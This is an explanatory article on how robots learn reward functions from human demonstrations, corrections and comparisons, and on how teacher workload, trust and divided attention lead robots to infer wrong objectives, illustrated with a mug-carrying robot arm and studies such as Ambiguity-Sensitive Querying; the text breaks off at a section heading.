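# How workload and trust limit the feedback people give robots about their objectives

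## How robots learn objectives from people, and what workload and trust mean

Reward learning is an area of robotics and artificial intelligence in which machines infer what people want from how people behave towards them. People, expert or not, often cannot write down their objectives in advance completely, accurately and in a form that a robot's planner can use, as Sanneman (2023) notes in the doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*. So the robot learns from a teacher, a person who shows it the task, corrects it or answers its questions.

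What a robot learns from a person depends on that person's state. A distracted teacher will probably give worse lessons, and a teacher who trusts the robot too much may stop giving them. Human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, has names for these conditions (workload, situation awareness, trust, reliance) and imperfect ways of measuring them.

### A mug, a laptop and a person

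In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a robot arm that has to carry a mug of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a person sitting nearby. They return to this scene in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026). The arm should keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. Each of these goals corresponds to a feature, a measurable aspect of behaviour: how nearly vertical the mug is, its height above the table, and its horizontal distances from the laptop and the person.

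A reward function turns the four measurements into one score, which the robot then tries to maximise. The simplest kind is linear:

R(s) = θ·φ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + θ₃φ₃(s) + θ₄φ₄(s)

Here s is a state, a snapshot of the scene. The list φ(s) contains the feature measurements in that snapshot, and θ is the list of reward weights, which set how much each feature counts and whether it raises or lowers the reward. Height above the table gets a negative weight because lower is better, and the other three weights are positive. The robot scores a trajectory, the arm's path from start to finish, by adding up the rewards of all the states along it.

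A made-up example shows how the weights affect the robot's choice of path. Suppose two paths hold the mug equally upright and equally low. Summed along the path, A scores 4 for distance from the laptop and 3 for distance from the person, while B scores 2 and 6. With a weight of 1 on the laptop and 2 on the person, A's total is 4 + 6 = 10 and B's is 2 + 12 = 14, so the robot takes B. If the weights are swapped, A's total is 11 and B's is 10, so the robot takes A. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, since doubling every weight doesn't change the ranking of paths.

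The linear form is crude. Taken literally, it rewards the hundredth centimetre of distance from the laptop as much as the first. It also requires a list of features, which designers write by hand, learn from data or get from a language model. If the list omits the cable trailing across the table, teaching cannot give the cable a weight. In the mug example, the list is complete, so the robot only has to learn θ.

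### Four kinds of feedback

Teachers mostly convey the weights through demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and ratings. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows how to interpret all of these as choices, with each kind of feedback drawn from a different set of options. The robot assumes that the teacher's choice comes close to maximising the teacher's reward. How close depends on the rationality parameter, β, which measures how reliably a person's behaviour follows their preferences. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of weights under which the choice was a good one and lower the probability of the rest.

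In a comparison, the robot shows the teacher the whole choice set, which is two trajectories, and the teacher picks one. If the teacher prefers B to A above, and the robot takes the answer at face value, then 2θ₃ + 6θ₄ must be at least 4θ₃ + 3θ₄, so the weight on the person is at least two thirds of the weight on the laptop. The robot learns only this inequality, which rules out all the weights on one side of a plane in the space of possible weights. It learns nothing about tilt or height, because the two paths are the same on those features. Merker and colleagues favour comparisons because they take little effort from the teacher, who only has to pick. Any request by the robot for feedback, including a comparison, is called a query.

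A demonstration is a choice from every path the arm could have taken. If the teacher guides the arm round the table by hand, the robot infers that no other path would have pleased them much more, which can rule out far more reward functions than one comparison. But the teacher has to find such a path, and robots usually assume they have. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), for example, defines demonstrations as optimal under the person's internal reward function. Jeon and colleagues add a second risk, which is that the robot has to guess the set of alternatives because nobody shows it to the robot, and a wrong guess can lead to wrong weights.

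A teacher corrects a robot by changing what it is already doing, for example by pushing its arm aside as it heads towards a laptop. The push moves the arm at only one moment, so the robot has to work out what whole trajectory the teacher wanted. In Jeon and colleagues' version, the robot bends its planned path smoothly to pass through the new point, and treats the bent path as better than those that other pushes would have produced. Some robots follow the new path and learn nothing further. A robot that learns a reward from the push can also apply the correction elsewhere. In an example from *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a robot that a person has moved closer to one table will also move closer to a second.

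Ratings look like the simplest form of feedback, with the teacher giving +1 for approval or −1 for disapproval. Jeon and colleagues interpret +1 as meaning that the robot's path was at least as good as the one the teacher expected, and −1 as meaning that the teacher expected better. The same path past the laptop can therefore earn approval from someone who feared a spill and disapproval from someone who assumed the robot was competent.

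The scheme also covers behaviour that people don't intend as teaching. A person who can switch the robot off chooses between "off" and "do nothing", so a robot that follows the scheme also learns when the person does nothing. If a teacher sits still while the mug passes the laptop, the scheme counts that as endorsing the path.

### A game in which only one player knows the reward

Teachers usually want the robot to learn, and they can choose what to show it. The account so far instead treats the teacher as someone who does what they like best while the robot draws conclusions. When teachers choose what to show, the person and the robot both take an active part in value alignment, the problem of getting a machine's objectives to match those of the people it serves. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formulated this problem as a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.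 "Inverse reinforcement learning" means working back from behaviour to reward. In the game, the person and the robot share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is.

To play the game well, each party has to reason about what the other thinks. The robot's belief about the objective assigns a probability to each possibility, and the person's best action depends on that belief. To interpret the action, the robot has to consider what the person took its belief to be, and so on without end. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) proposed a solution based on research into how people teach each other. A pedagogic person chooses actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. A pragmatic robot takes this into account when it interprets the actions, much as a listener works out what a speaker must have meant. The regress ends at a fixed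 point, where the person's way of choosing actions and the robot's way of interpreting them fit each other.

In their kitchen example, the person wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that the plan is salad. Only the salad needs chopped spinach. At the second turn, the person waits. A literal robot interprets the person's actions as if the person assumes it already knows the recipe, and it fails to work out the right dish. Given the same actions, a pragmatic robot reasons that a person who wanted salad would have reached for the spinach, so it switches to soup.

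In the mug example, the best demonstration depends on what the robot currently believes. Suppose the robot has the weight for tilt about right but gives the laptop almost no weight. The most useful demonstration is then a detour around the laptop, wider than anyone would bother with in daily life. If the robot's mistake concerns the person instead, the same detour may teach it almost nothing. The ideal teacher has to know the robot's current mistake before each demonstration, because every demonstration changes what the robot believes.

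Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot observe a robot's belief. Their model assumes that the person can compute it or infer it from the robot's actions, and treats any errors as random noise in the person's actions. They calculated how often the pair would cook the right dish when there were four recipes, using a mathematical model of the human. With a fairly reliable simulated person (β = 5), the pedagogic and pragmatic pair succeeded 97% of the time, against 46% for literal interpretation. With a very noisy one (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%. The advantage of teaching pedagogically therefore nearly disappears if the teacher is erratic, and the model treats a teacher who keeps misjudging the robot's belief as erratic.

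Assuming that people's errors are random noise may even be too optimistic. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) describes a robot that already knows where to stack each dish and is unsure only how high to carry it. To resolve this, the robot shows a person trajectories that differ in height and ignores where the plates end up. The person concludes that the robot is still confused about stacking. This error is systematic, and it would lead the person to teach stacking next instead of carrying height.

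In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) argue that human cognitive limits may make it difficult or intractable to track the robot's beliefs through a whole interaction. They don't measure this, but it is plausible. Even in the mug example, the belief is a spread of probabilities over four weights, with links between them, and the teacher would have to keep updating it while steering a mug of hot coffee.

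### Teach, explain, teach again

Sanneman and Shah's remedy, which they call transparent value alignment, is to have the robot report what it has learned. After the teacher gives feedback, the robot updates its weights and offers a reward explanation, which is any information about its current reward function. For example, it might report a high weight on keeping the mug upright, a moderate one on avoiding the person, and almost none on avoiding the laptop. The teacher compares this with what they want, notices that the laptop's weight is too low, and demonstrates a wide detour around it. The robot then updates and reports again. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* describes a similar exchange, in which the robot is both listener and speaker.

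The loop replaces a hard inference with a statement that the teacher can read or hear. Research on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning aims for the robot's values to converge eventually on the teacher's, but *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) points out that it gives nobody a way to check whether they have. The loop's explanation at least lets a teacher spot a gross error. It does not prove that the values match, since the teacher may misread it or approve weights that produce unwelcome behaviour in a layout they did not think of.

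The explanation also takes attention from a person who may have little to spare, and it helps only people who understand it and trust it the right amount.

### Workload

Workload is the mental resources a task demands relative to those the person has available. Sanneman and Shah (2022) adopt this definition from Raja Parasuraman and colleagues in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*. So the same explanation can be easy to process for an idle teacher but too much for one who is guiding the arm. A person who is too busy may miss some or all of it.

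How much work overloads a person depends partly on what else they are doing. The psychologist Christopher Wickens argued that people draw on several separate pools of mental resources. The pools differ by stage (perceiving and thinking, or selecting and carrying out an action), by code (spatial or verbal), by sense (sight or hearing), and within sight by whether the task needs sharp central vision or a peripheral sense of movement. Two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same pool, which is why a driver copes better with spoken directions than with written ones. Somebody steering a mug past a laptop is using their eyes and their spatial sense, so on this theory a spoken report from the robot should disturb them less than text on a screen, though it still takes some thought to follow.

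Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed with pilots in mind and published in 1988. After finishing a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration, each on a 21-point scale from 0 to 100. In the original procedure, people also compare the six factors in pairs to determine how much weight each rating gets. The current recommendation is to skip this step and take the plain average.

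Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, describe several problems with such a score. People rate the whole task after finishing it, so the score blends peak, average and total load. Thirty easy seconds with the mug and two very hard ones between the laptop and the person's elbow produce a single number, even though the lesson may have gone wrong in those two seconds. The scale's intervals are also uneven, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than 60. Doing badly can make a task feel more demanding, so a high score may be a result of poor performance rather than its cause. Averaging the ratings treats attention as a single pool, so the score does not show which of Wickens's pools was overloaded. There is no agreed standard for correcting the score, and one review that Babaei and colleagues cite found 68 definitions of mental workload.

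For reward learning there is a further gap. A teacher who never thought about the laptop may quite honestly report an easy task.

Performance measures avoid some of this. Researchers can make the main task harder and measure how well people keep up. They can also add a second task, such as responding to tones, and take poor results on it as a sign that the main task has used up people's spare capacity. But people can mask a rising load on the main task by trying harder. If Wickens is right, a second task also reveals a shortage only in the resource pools it draws on, so someone whose eyes are fully occupied may still respond well to tones.

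### Situation awareness

A teacher can have spare capacity and still not know what is going on. Knowing what is going on is called situation awareness, and Mica Endsley's standard account has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will come next. Somebody watching the arm may see that the mug passes a hand's breadth from the laptop (level one), understand that this is because the robot gives the laptop hardly any weight (level two), and foresee that the mug will pass just as close tomorrow, when the laptop is on the other side (level three). The third level is the most useful to a teacher but the hardest to reach by watching, because a robot with the wrong weights can behave well in the current layout.

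Awareness of the robot matters here as much as awareness of the table. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), people overseeing an AI system need to know its current and projected performance and what information it has. Sanneman and Shah use the three levels of awareness to define what explanations should cover: what the system did, why it did it, and what it would do next or in other circumstances. Explanations can add to workload or reduce it. They give people more to process, but a person who doesn't know what the robot is doing has to work it out unaided, which also takes effort.

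Endsley also devised the main test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique or SAGAT. Researchers stop a simulated task at random moments and question the person about it. How far is the mug from the laptop? Why did the arm go round the left side? Where will it go if somebody moves the chair? They then mark the answers against the true state of affairs. This makes SAGAT more objective than a rating, and for a learning robot part of the truth is easy to obtain, since the current weights sit in its memory. (How well a person can state the robot's reward function or act on it, their reward understanding, has measures of its own.)

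The test covers only what its designers thought to ask. Researchers must also be able to pause the task, which is awkward when the teacher's hands are on the robot arm. Most driving studies have used simulators for this reason. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* mentions long-standing doubts about how well simulator results carry over to real roads, and uses replays of real driving instead. A good score does not guarantee good teaching either. Sanneman and Shah treat situation awareness as necessary but not sufficient for performance.

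### Trust and reliance

Most of this literature follows John Lee and Katrina See in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is the behavior that follows, such as accepting the robot's advice or leaving it to work unchecked. People often rely on robots they trust, but trust and reliance can also differ. A teacher with a deadline may let the arm carry the mug unwatched despite expecting an accident, and a teacher who trusts the arm completely may still watch it closely because the laptop is new.

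Much work on explainable AI has aimed to raise trust. Sanneman and Shah, following Lee and See, hold that more trust is good only if the machine merits it. The goal is calibrated trust, which matches what the robot can do. Too much trust leads to overuse, and too little leads to disuse. A single overall level of trust is not enough, because a robot is seldom equally good at everything. The mug-carrying arm may merit full confidence about keeping coffee in the mug and none about the laptop. Sanneman and Shah call trust in particular functions or contexts local, and trust in the system as a whole global. People also need global trust, because they will eventually put the robot in a situation that is new to both of them.

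Researchers measure trust as an attitude with questionnaires, which may ask whether people trust the system's outputs and whether they would follow its advice, sometimes before and after an explanation. They measure behaviour by counting decisions. Compliance, for example, is the number of a person's decisions that match the robot's. What people say they would do on a questionnaire can differ from what they do once the robot arm is moving. Counting decisions, however, doesn't reveal the reasons for them. A person may let the arm run unchecked because they are confident in it or because they have no attention left, and they may agree with the robot only because they had reached the same view on their own. Sanneman and Shah recommend using a trust scale and a behavioural measure together.

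Establishing that trust is calibrated also requires measuring what the robot can do. Counting errors is enough for a robot that sorts parts, but for one that learns objectives, somebody has to compare the learned weights with what the teacher really wants. According to Sanneman's thesis, nobody has direct access to what the teacher really wants in many real settings.

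## How divided attention turns into a wrong reward function

Reward learning usually assumes that teachers come close to choosing what they like best, and the rationality parameter β measures how close. The standard formula for this is:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β θ·φ(τ))

Here θ·φ(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory τ. The probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its reward, and β sets how fast. At β = 0 the teacher picks at random, and at very high β they nearly always pick the best path. If the only options are paths A and B from the mug example, worth 10 and 14, a teacher with β = 0.5 picks B 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.1 picks it 60% of the time.

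Roboticists call such a teacher noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) note that designers often leave β out, which is the same as setting it to 1, or use one rule-of-thumb value for every kind of feedback.

In the formula, β appears only multiplied by θ, so the robot can't distinguish strong preferences followed carelessly from weak preferences followed carefully. This hardly matters when a single β covers everything, because the weights keep their relative sizes, but people rarely spread their attention that evenly.

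### Not caring and not attending look the same

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own rationality parameter:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + β₃θ₃φ₃(τ) + β₄θ₄φ₄(τ))

If feature 3 is distance from the laptop, β₃ measures how reliably the teacher's actions reflect θ₃, their concern for the laptop. Even a diligent teacher can have a low β₃, because keeping a mug upright while steering it around two obstacles is hard, some movements are physically awkward, and an object at the edge of the table may never get in the way during the lesson.

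Suppose one teacher cares a great deal about the laptop (θ₃ = 5) but is busy watching the coffee (β₃ = 0.2), while another cares only a little (θ₃ = 1) but pays full attention (β₃ = 1). The product is 1 in both cases, so if the two agree on everything else, the formula gives every path the same probability for both of them. Offered two paths that differ only by one unit of distance from the laptop, each teacher takes the one farther from the laptop about 73% of the time. More demonstrations would give a more precise estimate of the product but would not separate θ₃ from β₃.

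A robot that assumes full attention learns a laptop weight of 1 from both teachers, but the distracted teacher's true weight is 5. Suppose both teachers put a weight of 1 on the person and attend to that fully. To the distracted teacher, path A is then worth 5 × 4 + 3 = 23 and path B is worth 5 × 2 + 6 = 16. The robot scores them 7 and 8, so it takes B and carries the coffee closer to the laptop. In the extreme case of β₃ = 0, every value of the laptop weight θ₃ fits the demonstrations equally well.

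Comparisons have this problem too. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies them mainly for language models, where people judge which of two answers is better. If people split evenly between two options, the options may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to see. Xing calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". Under the standard model, an even split implies a small difference in reward in both cases.

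Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most people choose correctly in every comparison. In one of Xing's examples, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. Under one setting of the example, people prefer A to B and A to C only 60% of the time, because the differences are hard to spot, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time, because that difference is obvious. The standard model fits one score per option to all three results, and it ranks B above A because B beats C by a much wider margin than A does.

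Collecting more answers of the same kind only makes the robot more confident in the wrong ranking. Xing proves that any reward function can fit the observed choices if people may also have default tendencies, such as favouring whichever option comes first. When attention is low but known, more data does help, but the number of answers needed to tell which option is better grows with 1/β². Halving people's attention, β, therefore quadruples the number of questions.

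### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

The product of β and θ is a small instance of a much more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair: a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward into behaviour, and it includes all the person's skill, biases and lapses. They ask which pairs could have produced the behaviour the robot observes.

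Far too many combinations of what a person wants and how they act on it could explain the same movements. A teacher who guides the mug carefully round the laptop may want to keep the laptop dry and be fairly good at doing so. They may also want nothing and be moving the arm out of habit, or value those exact movements for their own sake and execute them perfectly. They may even want to soak the laptop but always do the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not resolve the ambiguity.

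The usual remedy in machine learning is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and find that it doesn't help. The silly pairs are among the shortest, because each adds only a line or two to a description of the behaviour. The perverse version of any sensible pair is about as short as the original, since it only adds two minus signs. They also argue that the true pair is more complicated than the silly ones, but the argument is qualitative and they label the claim a conjecture. The result about minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture, though it assumes a reasonable programming language.

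Behaviour alone cannot rule out the silly pairs. That takes additional assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People make them about each other all the time, and mostly agree on them. The noisy-choice formula already contains one, because β cannot be negative, so nobody in the model systematically pursues what they dislike. Under this assumption, a teacher who reliably keeps the mug away from the laptop must want it kept away, and only the strength of that preference is uncertain. This ambiguity is far smaller than the general one, but it is enough to make the robot move the mug along the wrong path.

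Some ambiguity in reward learning is harmless. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a well-known case in which the robot adds a bonus for entering a situation and subtracts it on leaving. This changes the reward function but not the best behaviour. But confusing inattention with indifference matters, because the two interpretations lead the robot to act differently.

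A good fit to the data also does not show which interpretation of the behaviour is right. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates a decision-maker who overlooks some obstacles, such as traffic cones or parked cars. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning wrongly assumes that this decision-maker has unlimited attention, yet there may always be a plausible reward function that explains the behaviour well enough. The robot would then predict its teacher's behaviour well but have learned an objective the teacher would reject.

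### Measuring how reliable a teacher is

If the robot knew β, it could divide it out and recover θ. Ghosal and colleagues measured β by asking a person to teach a reward function the robot already knew, then finding the value of β that best explained the person's feedback. They tested this in simulated grid worlds where the reward depended on the colours of the squares, using four known rewards and five pieces of feedback on each. They then used the fitted β to learn an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. This worked about as well as using the true β, and much better than assuming β = 1 when the simulated teacher was very erratic.

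They also found that it is worse to overestimate a teacher than to underestimate one. Suppose path A is better than B by one unit of reward, and the teacher slips and picks B. A robot that assumes β = 1 gives this slip a probability of 27% under the true reward, so the true reward remains plausible. A robot that assumes β = 5 gives it less than 1%, and nearly rules out the true reward after one mistake. Underestimating a perfect teacher does less damage because the true reward still fits their choices as well as any other, and the robot is only less certain than it could be. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a newer method, which learned best from scarce data when its estimate of the demonstrator's rationality was deliberately low.

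Neglecting a laptop, however, is a systematic error rather than random noise, so it matters how well a fitted β copes with such errors. Ghosal and colleagues simulated several and found that fitting β helped with short-sighted teachers and with teachers who fixate on the most intense moments, but made no difference with overoptimistic ones. Even where it helped, the robot often did much worse than one that was given the teacher's actual bias.

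Their test with real people had only seven participants, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The controls for demonstrating were deliberately slippery, and fitting β improved what the robot learned from the resulting demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly.

A β fitted this way is a single number for each type of feedback. The robot could learn from it that a person's demonstrations are less reliable than their comparisons, but not that the person watches the coffee and forgets the laptop. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how a robot should get the number outside the laboratory, since fitting it requires getting a person to adopt a made-up objective. People's attention may also differ between the calibration session and an ordinary morning when the phone is ringing.

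Other methods skip the calibration session. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) infers β and the preferences together, and reports that a wrong assumption about either one distorts the estimate of the other. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) draws on demonstrations from different people and describes each person's shortcomings in two parts, one of which is how accurately they estimate the true reward. Pooling people should help if one forgets the laptop and another forgets the coffee, but not if everybody forgets the laptop, because the method then has no differences to compare.

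### A robot that asks about what the teacher neglected

Merker and colleagues use a different method, called Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ). Their robot asks the teacher to pay attention to the laptop and then assumes that they did, instead of estimating how much attention they paid. In the example above, this would immediately distinguish the two teachers, because raising β₃ to 1 makes the product 5 for the one who cares a lot and leaves it at 1 for the one who cares a little.

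To decide what to ask about, the robot first measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations it already has. If the mug stays upright in all of them but passes the laptop at distances from a hand's breadth to half a metre, the teacher was probably controlling the tilt and not the distance.

What counts as high variance differs between features, so Merker and colleagues use simulation to establish a baseline for each one. For every subset of the features, they create a simulated teacher who attends closely to that subset (β = 80) and ignores the rest (β = 0). They generate 20 demonstrations from each teacher, repeatedly draw ten of the 20, and record the variance of every feature. This produces two distributions of variance for each feature, one for when a teacher is optimising it and one for when they are not.

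The robot then compares every set of features the teacher might have neglected and chooses the most probable one. With four features there are 16 possible sets, including none and all. Suppose the observed spread in laptop distance is nine times as likely under neglect as under attention, while the spread in each of the other three features is four times as likely under attention. If all the sets start out equally probable, neglect of the laptop alone becomes nine times as probable as no neglect and four times as probable as neglect of both the laptop and the person.

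This calculation treats the features as independent, which they often aren't. If the laptop sits next to the person, a path that swings away from one also swings away from the other. The method could also miss a teacher's neglect of the laptop if they always steered the mug past it at the same careless distance, because the low variance would look like care.

Each extra feature doubles the number of sets, and a real table is full of objects that nobody minds the robot passing. The features for these objects also vary a lot, so the robot would waste the teacher's attention by asking about the fork. Before looking at the variances, ASQ therefore uses a language model (GPT-5.2 in the experiments) to judge, for each feature, whether a typical person would expect a clearly undesirable outcome if the robot ignored it. If in doubt, the model should answer no.

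This filter supplies the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say no amount of behaviour can provide. The robot uses borrowed common sense about what people care about to decide which high variances to ask about. It may therefore miss unusual preferences. If a teacher wants the mug kept away from the apple for reasons of their own, the robot will probably never ask about it.

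Once the robot has chosen a feature, it states its uncertainty in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". The teacher then gives new demonstrations with that feature in mind.

In the last step, ASQ combines the old and new demonstrations, using one set of reward weights but different rationality parameters for the two batches. It sets β low for the laptop and high for everything else in the old demonstrations, and does the reverse in the new ones. The old demonstrations therefore have little effect on the laptop's weight, and if the teacher lets the mug tilt a bit while concentrating on the laptop, the robot doesn't infer that they have stopped caring about spills. Merker and colleagues chose the high and low values by testing them on simulated feedback.

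### What the simulations and the study found

The simulation used the same four features as the mug example, with a seven-jointed robot arm carrying a coffee cup. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two features, then up to five targeted ones. Merker and colleagues scored each learned reward by the true value of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest. They compared ASQ with robots that asked about random features and with an ideal robot that knew which features the teacher had neglected.

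ASQ did better than random questions whichever single feature was missing, and came close to the ideal robot. It also did better when two features were missing, though by an amount that varied from pair to pair. It kept its advantage when an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker were added as distractions. Neglecting a feature risks giving the robot a wrong objective, but the resulting behaviour may still be fine. In one exceptional case, the teacher ignored height above the table and the robot still did well from the start, because paths that were good on the other three features also happened to be low.

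These conditions favour ASQ because the simulated teacher follows the same noisy-choice formula that the robot assumes, with attention either on or off, and the benchmark comes from the same kind of teacher. The simulation is harsh in one respect, since a teacher asked about the laptop ignores everything else, while real people would probably still pay some attention to the coffee.

In the study with real people, 12 participants guided a Franka arm by hand under three conditions. In the unguided condition, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In the rollout condition, it first carried the mug in the way it currently estimated to be best. In the explanation condition, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Each participant gave three demonstrations of each of two tasks under every condition, for a total of 216. The missing feature was distance from the person in one task and distance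 from the laptop in the other.

The researchers told participants all four objectives in advance and reminded them before each condition. This rules out genuine indifference, so any difference between conditions has to come from attention or from how the robot interprets the demonstrations. The study didn't test the robot's ability to find the gap, because the explanation was designed to always name the right feature. The faulty first batch of demonstrations was also a fixed set rather than the participants' own.

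| Condition | Change in reward | NASA-TLX | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Rollout | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The change in reward compares the learned objective before and after the new demonstrations, normalised by the range of true rewards. The reward improved only with explanations, and the gain was small, about two hundredths of the range. The difference from each of the other two conditions was statistically significant (p < .001). In those conditions, three more demonstrations slightly lowered the reward.

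It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the explanation. The robot reweighted old and new demonstrations only in the explanation condition, because it had information about what people had been thinking about only in that condition. When Merker and colleagues switched the reweighting off, the gain vanished, and the change after explanations (−0.017) was similar to that in the other conditions. When they applied the reweighting in every condition, explanations still did best, but the conditions no longer differed significantly (p ≥ .183).

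In this study, an explanation without reweighting had no measurable benefit, and most of the improvement may have come from reweighting. With 12 participants, though, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that explanations add nothing. Merker and colleagues also had a good reason not to reweight in the other conditions. A robot that silently assumes its teacher is concentrating on the laptop will sometimes be wrong, and people who had only watched the robot often misidentified what it was missing. The explanation gives the robot grounds for its assumption. But the study doesn't show what happens when the robot names the wrong feature. Reweighting would then discount the old demonstrations where the teacher had been careful.

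The demonstrations suggest why the reweighting mattered so much. After an explanation, people kept the mug hardly any further from the named object on average than they did without one, but they handled the other features less consistently. In the task about the person, distance from the laptop varied between participants more than three times as much as in the unguided condition, and how upright they kept the mug varied nearly twice as much. They had focused on one feature, as instructed, and paid less attention to the others. A robot that pools all the demonstrations learns from this variation that the other features matter less, so correcting for one neglected feature leads it to undervalue several others.

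Participants also interpreted the feature that the robot named in different ways. Some took uncertainty about "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer than they had before. Others took it as a request to stay as far away as possible. Naming a feature directs people's attention to it but doesn't tell them which aspect of it the robot is uncertain about. Merker and colleagues suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour and having the robot first ask whether the feature matters. Without that question, a person who doesn't care about the laptop may demonstrate caution only because the robot mentioned it.

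The researchers had expected explanations to reduce workload, since people would have less to think about. The workload scores in the table do not differ significantly (p = .480), and neither do the separate ratings, such as those for mental demand and effort. Participants moved the same arm through the same kind of path the same number of times, taking about 15 to 17 seconds each time. There was no time pressure, and the scores were low throughout. The study therefore gives little evidence about overloaded teachers, for whom the method would presumably matter most. Explanations might also reduce the number of demonstrations people need to give, but this design kept that number constant.

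Participants did not favour any condition overall either. Those who liked explanations said it was easier to concentrate on one aspect than on several at once. Those who liked watching the robot found it easier to correct a concrete path than to act on a description. One participant who preferred no guidance said that knowing what confused the robot made them think harder about how to convey the correction.

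*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker and colleagues) criticizes its own method, ASQ, for returning the work to someone who has already struggled with it, and lets the teacher answer comparisons instead.

### Corrections, one feature at a time

When a teacher with divided attention guides the robot through a whole task, the robot may infer that they don't care about something they merely neglected. If the teacher instead corrects the robot by pushing its arm, it may make the opposite mistake and infer that they wanted a change they made by accident. Somebody who presses the arm down towards the table will easily tip the mug as well, because it is hard to move one part of a seven-jointed arm without disturbing the rest.

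Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2018, which *Physical Interaction as Communication* describes in full. The robot compares the path it had planned with the path that the push implies, and looks at how much each feature has changed. The simplest learning rule then adjusts every weight in proportion:

new θ = old θ + α (φ(pushed path) − φ(planned path))

The number α sets how fast the robot learns. Suppose a push improves closeness to the table by 0.4 and worsens uprightness by 0.3. With α = 1, the robot raises the weight on closeness by 0.4 and lowers the weight on uprightness by 0.3, so the teacher has accidentally taught it to give less weight to avoiding spills. Under the one-at-a-time rule, the robot assumes the teacher meant to change a single feature and updates only the weight on the feature that changed most. The teacher can correct another feature a moment later.

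In simulation, the two rules performed identically with a perfect teacher. A noisy teacher, who tended to pull the cup towards their own body while lowering it, had to make corrections at 5.24 time steps on average under the rule that updates every feature, compared with 3.56 under the rule that updates one feature at a time. The extra corrections were needed to undo what the robot had learned from the teacher's accidental movements.

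A study with 12 people and a real robot arm gave a more mixed result. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, the one-at-a-time robot ended up with a more accurate reward function. When only the height was wrong, that robot was better at leaving the angle alone but significantly worse at learning the height. Across both tasks, it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what they had taught, but they didn't spend less time or force correcting it.

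The result for height may be worse because the rule learns only from the feature that a push changes most. If a push improves height by 0.3 but tips the cup by 0.4, the robot learns only from the tipping and ignores the correction the teacher intended. In the noisy-choice model, the rule treats β as zero for every feature but one, much as ASQ treats it as low for features that the teacher wasn't asked about. ASQ tells the teacher which feature to attend to, while a robot learning from corrections has to guess the feature from the push. However, that robot can guess again immediately, and the teacher needs no instructions.

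Both methods assume that the robot's list of features includes whatever the teacher has in mind. If somebody pushes the mug away from a trailing cable that isn't on the list, a robot using the one-at-a-time rule will attribute the push to whichever listed feature changed most. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) therefore had the robot learn less from corrections that none of its features explain. This helps keep it from learning the wrong thing, but doesn't identify why a correction went unexplained. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* warns that missing features can also distort estimates of a person's expertise, so the robot may mistake a careful teacher who is worried about the cable for a careless one.

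## Which questions to ask a person, how many and when

A robot that learns from comparisons has to choose which two paths to show, and it can choose a pair too similar for a person to compare. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate, when every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. If the robot asks whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1, a correct answer would rule out half the possibilities, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart.

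### Scoring a question before asking it

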